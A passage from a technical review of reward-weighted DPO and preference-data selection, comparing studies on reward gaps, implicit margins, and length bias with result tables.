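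Weighting did better on both HH and TL;DR, but if the two methods were equally good, a lead at least this large in either direction would occur about 40% of the time on HH and 20% on TL;DR. The strength of the weighting seemed to make little difference. On HH, a reward model not used in training scored the responses −1.010 on average with ordinary DPO, −0.961 with α = 0.5 and −0.962 with α = 1.

How the gaps are estimated may matter more. Ordinary reward models score each response separately, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the gap from both responses together. Its predictions matched human labels on 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. When they used its predictions to set the DPO weights, the judges preferred the resulting policy in 47.2% of comparisons and the one trained with ordinary gaps in 40.2%, a difference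 that could again be due to chance.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* tests required margins on controlling the sentiment and toxicity of text. Its loss gave the highest reward for a given KL divergence more often than DPO did.

### When a program computes the reward

In some problems, a program can calculate the reward exactly, so mistakes by a reward model can't obscure the effect of weighting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied several such problems in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. In one, the *orienteering problem*, a traveller with a limited travel budget chooses which places to visit, and in what order, to collect as many prizes as possible. The reward is the sum of the prizes collected. A neural network builds the route one stop at a time, much as a language model writes a response one token at a time.

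The network generates many routes for each problem, and the loss compares them in pairs. There is no reference model, so the margin is a constant times the difference between the two routes' log-probabilities, with a correction for length. Each pair has the weight

ω = 1 + λ · Δ / (average gap in the batch),

where λ sets the strength of the weighting. With λ = 0.5, a near-tie has a weight of 1, an average pair 1.5, and a pair with five times the average gap 3.5. Dividing by the average makes the weights independent of the reward's scale, which wDPO has to handle through β₂.

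Zhang and colleagues motivate the weight by comparison with the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected reward fastest. For two routes τ₁ and τ₂ that the policy samples independently, it equals the average of

½ (r₁ − r₂) · (∇ log π(τ₁) − ∇ log π(τ₂)).

Preference losses push in the same directions, but an unweighted loss doesn't scale each push by the reward gap. The same reasoning applies to online DPO at the start of an iteration, when all margins are zero and the responses come from the current policy. At that point, regression and reward difference optimization with α = 1 follow the policy gradient exactly. wDPO moves only partway towards it, because its weight doesn't fall below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues note that a closer match to the policy gradient doesn't guarantee a higher reward or stable training.

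They tested two versions of the loss. The ordered version, −ω · log σ(m), has the same form as wDPO. The all-pair version adds a term for the opposite preference:

L = −ω · log σ(m) − log σ(−m).

This works like a soft label with probability ω / (1 + ω), and its optimum is at a margin of m = log ω. With λ = 0.5, the optimal margin is 0 for a tie, 0.41 for an average gap and 1.25 for a gap five times the average. This target is finite and grows only logarithmically with the gap, so it differs from the optimum that soft labels or regression would give.

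The main experiments used the all-pair version. On orienteering problems with 100 places, the size used in training, it collected an average of 33.29 in prizes, hardly more than the 33.26 for unweighted preference optimization. On problems with 500 places, without further training, it collected 74.9, compared with 35.7 for the unweighted method. But on 500-place problems of another type, where lower cost is better, the unweighted method did slightly better, with a cost of 16.56 against 16.60.

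These comparisons change both the weight and the target, but a smaller experiment on the 100-place orienteering problem varies them separately. The table gives results after 20 rounds of training, all with the same length correction.

| Version | λ | Average prize, best route | Average prize, all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.5 | 32.22 | 30.83 |
| All-pair | 0 | 32.29 | 30.82 |
| All-pair | 0.5 | 32.82 | 31.59 |
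| All-pair | 1 | 32.12 | 30.75 |
| All-pair | 2 | 32.54 | 31.09 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weighting consistently improves on λ = 0, but the score for λ = 1 is lower than for λ = 0. Scores also fall and then rise as λ increases from 0.5 to 2, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences.

The row for λ = 0 is puzzling because the network clearly learned. At λ = 0, the two terms of the all-pair loss have equal weight, so the loss is lowest when every margin is zero and the network should learn no preference between routes, as Zhang and colleagues note in an appendix. The run may have used the ordinary unweighted loss instead. If so, the ordered version, which is the closest to wDPO, gained nothing from its weights on this problem. The best result came from the all-pair version with λ = 0.5, which also gives each margin a finite target.

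## Whether pairs with large reward gaps teach more

wDPO gives a pair more weight when its reward gap is large, on the assumption that the policy learns more from such pairs. Experiments with data selection partly support this, since training on the pairs with the largest gaps usually worked better than training on random pairs. But the policy may already favour the better response in such a pair, or the gap may come from a mistake or bias in the reward model. A reward model that favours long responses, for example, tends to produce its largest gaps where the chosen response is much longer.

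### What a large gap can mean

The main argument for pairs with large reward gaps is that their labels are more reliable. A small scoring error can reverse the label on a near-tie but not on a pair with a gap of 3. Large-gap pairs probably also show a clearer contrast, because two responses with very different scores are more likely to differ in something that matters.

An early method based on this reasoning, RS-DPO (2024), samples several responses to each prompt and keeps only pairs whose reward gap exceeds a threshold. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites RS-DPO as evidence that large gaps help, but also cites two papers that found moderate gaps more useful.

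A pair with a large reward gap may teach the policy little, because the policy may already distinguish the two responses easily. A large gap can also mean that the rejected response is unusually bad, perhaps because the prompt makes little sense. The R.I.P filter described earlier removes such prompts, while wDPO gives their pairs extra weight. A large gap may also come from an error in the reward model's scores.

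### The reward gap and the implicit margin

The reward gap Δ comes from the reward model and the implicit margin m from the policy. The two match under the optimal policy, but during training they can differ widely, even in sign.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a dataset of Gemma 2 responses. In the first, the model had to answer whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same with a 0 for false or a 1 for true. The reward model scored the chosen response, a 0 with an explanation, 6.9 points above the rejected one, a 1 alone. The policy's margin was 6.3, so it already favoured the chosen response almost as strongly.

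In the second example, the model had to give the name for Zulu soldiers, or write "No answer" if the name wasn't in the passage. The name wasn't there, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above "No answer". The policy's margin was −5.5, so it favoured the correct response. With β₂ = 1, wDPO would give this mislabelled pair a weight of 0.998.

Such disagreements seem to be common. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) calculated reward gaps and implicit margins for several preference datasets and found hardly any correlation between them. The implicit margins came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Margins from a 1-billion-parameter model agreed closely with these, so random error in the margins probably does not explain the weak correlation.

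### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues combine the two quantities in a score called *alignment potential*:

M = |Δ| − |m|.

The score is high when the difference between the two responses is large under the reward model and small under the policy. The Tabasco pair scores 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6 and the Zulu pair 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, both below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

The absolute values are meant to guard against reward-model errors. Without them, the Zulu pair would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, almost seven times the average for that version of the formula. When Huang and colleagues selected the top 10% of pairs with each version, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often for the version with absolute values. But that version also gives a low score to a pair on which the policy is confidently wrong, even though correcting that mistake might help the most.

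DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair at the start of training, so Huang and colleagues replace it with the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, multiplied by a constant. The constant needs tuning because it sets how much this difference counts relative to the reward model's gap.

They used the alignment potential score to select 40% of the pairs in existing datasets, about 24,000, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on them with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities and no reference model. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, and the Arena-Hard results by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by alignment potential also did better than selecting by the largest reward gap or the smallest implicit margin.

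The advantage was less clear when the policy generated new data. Huang and colleagues started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added 10,000 pairs from different sources. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO:

| Added pairs | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected |
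|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 29.80% | 28.32% |
| More UltraFeedback prompts, no selection | 35.0% | 42.67% | 41.67% |
| Rewritten prompts, largest reward gaps | 31.4% | 39.97% | 40.74% |
| Rewritten prompts, highest alignment potential | 35.4% | 42.82% | 45.00% |

Here selecting by reward gap did worse than not selecting, although the prompts also differed. Selecting by alignment potential raised the uncorrected win rate by 3.3 points over no selection, but the length-controlled rate by only 0.15, so most of the gain may come from longer responses. With the SimPO loss, both selection methods scored at least 4 points higher than no selection on both benchmarks for this model.

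Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest difference between Δ and m reaches the same error in less than half as many steps as random sampling. The proof assumes a perfectly accurate reward model, a separate parameter for each response, and soft labels that stop the margin at Δ. None of these assumptions holds for online DPO as Chen and colleagues use it.

OPTune resets its reference model in every iteration, so with DPO's own margin, alignment potential would equal the reward gap. Alignment potential could still be useful for stored pairs if the program measured their margins against the SFT model. The wine-stain pair had a reward gap of 1.2, and its margin was 0.7 after one pass and 1.4 after two. Its alignment potential would fall from 0.5 to −0.2, which suggests that training on it should stop.

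### Selecting pairs with two high margins

Huang and colleagues take a large implicit margin to mean that the policy has little left to learn from a pair. Deng and colleagues instead prefer pairs with large implicit margins, because they use the margin as a second check on the label. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Deng and colleagues compute the margin with a separate small model trained on 2,000 pairs. A large margin from that model does not show that the policy in training has already learned the difference.

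Their method, BeeS, first converts each margin into a number between 0 and 1:

p = (clip(margin, −2, U) + 2) / (U + 2),

where clip replaces values below −2 with −2 and values above an upper limit U with U. It then combines the number for the reward gap, p₁, with the one for the implicit margin, p₂:

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

Suppose U is 8 for both the reward gap and the implicit margin. A pair with a reward gap of 7 and an implicit margin of −1 has p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, so P = 0.5. A pair with a reward gap of 4 and an implicit margin of 4 has p₁ = p₂ = 0.6 and P = 0.69, so it ranks higher despite its smaller reward gap.

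Deng and colleagues compared selection methods by training Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They measured the trained models' win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest reward gap | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Reward gap near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
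| Most negative reward gap | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Choosing pairs with large reward gaps worked better than choosing pairs with gaps near zero on all three datasets, by 6 to 24 points. It also did much better than random selection on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. On HH it was 2 points behind random selection, which is within the margin of error for 400 test prompts. Choosing pairs with large implicit margins worked well on HH but badly on TL;DR, and only BeeS did well on all three datasets.

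Some rows have negative gaps because people or models other than the reward model labelled these datasets. OPTune has no such rows because its reward model assigns the labels.

The comparison with the full dataset is also misleading on TL;DR, because even 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by almost 10 points there, so part of the apparent benefit of selection may come from training for fewer steps.

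### Responses from the policy itself

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closer to online training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 6,000 pairs from either the original UltraFeedback or a version in which the same model had written the responses. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Pairs used for training | Other models' responses | The model's own responses |
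|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.74% | 31.51% |
| Similar responses | 28.19% | 34.95% |
| Largest reward gap | 26.28% | 35.10% |
| Largest implicit margin | 29.71% | 33.71% |
| BeeS | 30.03% | 36.36% |
| Full dataset | 28.64% | 32.31% |

"Similar responses" means pairs whose two responses score nearly the same on a measure based on the model's probabilities. On the model's own responses, these pairs did as well as the pairs with the largest reward gaps. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most of the differences between selection methods in that column could be due to chance.

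Deng and colleagues also tested BeeS in iterative DPO. In each of three rounds, the policy generated five responses to each of 20,000 prompts and was then trained on only 5,000 of the resulting pairs. When training started from Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the final length-controlled win rate was 32.3%, compared with 29.0% using all the pairs. When it started from the Instruct version, the win rate was 48.5%, compared with 44.5% using all the pairs. Selection shortened training but did not reduce the number of responses, so generation still took about 1.5 hours per round and scoring took about 2 hours.

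Even large reward gaps between the policy's own responses can be unreliable. Deng and colleagues rescored pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses, using a second reward model of similar accuracy. Many pairs with a large gap under the first model were nearly tied under the second.

### Two opposite rules for difficult pairs

Two papers rank pairs by implicit margin but recommend nearly opposite choices. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the pairs with the smallest margins, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps only those pairs.

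Gao and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss, −log σ(m), on models that have not trained on it. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and calculate the loss on the other half. They do this for three splits and average the losses for each pair. Since the loss falls as the margin m rises, the most difficult pairs have the lowest margins.

In their experiments, models from four families improved while training on easy pairs and got worse on the difficult ones. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier half of UltraFeedback:

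| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% |

The DPO results come from an earlier paper, so different training settings may account for some of the improvement.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. The best share of the data to use rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels did not seem to be the main problem, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. But those pairs probably include many near-ties, where neither response is clearly better. Deng and colleagues found that models learned pairs with strongly negative margins as quickly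 as those with large positive ones, which suggests that some of the harm comes from pairs the model learns easily.

Qi and colleagues calculate margins with a released Llama 3 model that had already been through iterative DPO, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. They used these pairs to train a different model, Tülu 3 8B, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Dataset | Smallest implicit margins | Random 10% | Full dataset |
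|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

The lead over random selection in length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points. That is less than the standard error of a single win rate, but the lead appeared on all four datasets.

Qi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that pairs with small margins change the policy more, because the DPO gradient contains the factor σ(−m). However, m here is the margin of the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair, while they rank pairs by another model's margins. They also call negative margins undesirable, but their ranking puts the most negative ones first.

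Qi and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, the method of Gao and colleagues. It did better than random selection for training reward models, but with DPO its length-controlled win rates were no higher than random selection's on any of the four datasets. This is not a fair test because it used only 10% of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that training on too small a share of easy pairs also lowers performance. Qi and colleagues' description of the method also differs from the original.

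Both studies define difficulty by the implicit margin, but they calculate it with differently trained models, which may explain why their results conflict. Gao and colleagues use models trained on the same dataset, so a very negative margin marks a pair that contradicts the rest of the data. The model that Qi and colleagues use learned its preferences from other data, so an equally negative margin may only mean that the preference was missing from that data. The evidence for removing difficult pairs is stronger, because the effect is larger and Deng and colleagues also got very poor results from the pairs with the most negative margins.

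### Contrast or better chosen responses

Large gaps may help simply because the chosen responses in those pairs tend to be better, since the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen responses accounts for most of the benefit of contrast.

Its theoretical argument assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

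π(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x).

A response becomes more probable if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π = π_w, so the policy learns exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. Making the rejected responses worse has little effect if it only changes text that rarely appears among the chosen ones.

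In the experiments, improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently improved the policy, but changing the quality of the rejected responses had little effect with the chosen ones fixed. Better chosen responses also helped when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed the same.

wDPO ignores this distinction. A pair with scores of 1 and −2 gets the same weight as a pair with scores of 4 and 1, because both gaps are 3. If the quality of the chosen response matters most, the second pair should usually be more useful, though comparing scores across prompts has its own problems.

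### From filtering to weighting

Most of this evidence comes from filtering, which gives the discarded pairs a weight of zero. Near-ties did poorly in Deng and colleagues' experiments, but wDPO still gives them at least half the weight of any other pair, so its effect, whether good or bad, should be much smaller than that of filtering.

Most of the experiments also used fixed datasets, where a large gap can mean that the reward model confirms a label from another source. In OPTune the same reward model supplies both the label and the gap, so a large gap is not independent evidence that the label is right.

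### When the reward model favours length

Suppose a reward model measures quality correctly but adds 0.5 points for every 100 tokens. Consider four pairs:

| Longer response | Difference in quality | Difference from length | Reward gap | wDPO weight (β₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better, 400 tokens longer | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Worse, 400 tokens longer | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
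| Worse, 200 tokens longer | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

In the last pair, the shorter response is so much better that it still gets the higher reward, but the gap is small. The two pairs with the largest weights both train the policy to write longer responses, even though the longer response is worse in one of them.

Pairs with large reward gaps can still have more accurate labels overall. Suppose differences in quality and length are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 point and 100 tokens. When the gap is 0.1, the chosen response is better in 57% of pairs and longer in 52%. When the gap is 1, it is better in 96% and longer in 67%, and when the gap is 3, it is better in almost all pairs and longer in 91%. Selecting pairs with large gaps therefore removes wrong labels but also strengthens the length bias.

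Under the same assumptions, the size of the effect depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Average extra length of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 36 tokens |
| wDPO, β₂ = 1 | 40 tokens |
| Weight proportional to the gap | 56 tokens |
| Keeping the quarter with the largest gaps | 74 tokens |
| Keeping the tenth with the largest gaps | 92 tokens |

wDPO adds only a little to a bias that ordinary DPO already has, while strict filtering more than doubles it. Over several iterations, even a small push could add up.

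Measurements from real training are mixed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, and correcting for length lowered the win rates of their Selective DPO models while raising those of their DPO models. Qi and colleagues found that the responses in their selected pairs were about 7% longer than the dataset's average, but length alone did not explain the benefit. When they trained reward models on the longest 10% of pairs instead, accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 75.9% for their method and 71.9% for random selection.

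Both of those methods select by implicit margin. BeeS also uses the reward gap. After three rounds in Deng and colleagues' iterative experiments, models trained with BeeS gave shorter responses than models trained with ordinary iterative DPO, by 6% for the base model and 3% for the Instruct model. But using both margins may have removed some of the length-driven pairs, and ordinary iterative DPO also favoured large reward gaps, because it paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses.

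None of these comparisons isolates the effect of weighting by the reward gap. Chen and colleagues could measure it by comparing the average response lengths of their DPO and wDPO models at the same ρ. To see whether wDPO exploits other errors in the reward model, they could also check whether human ratings of the responses rise with the reward.
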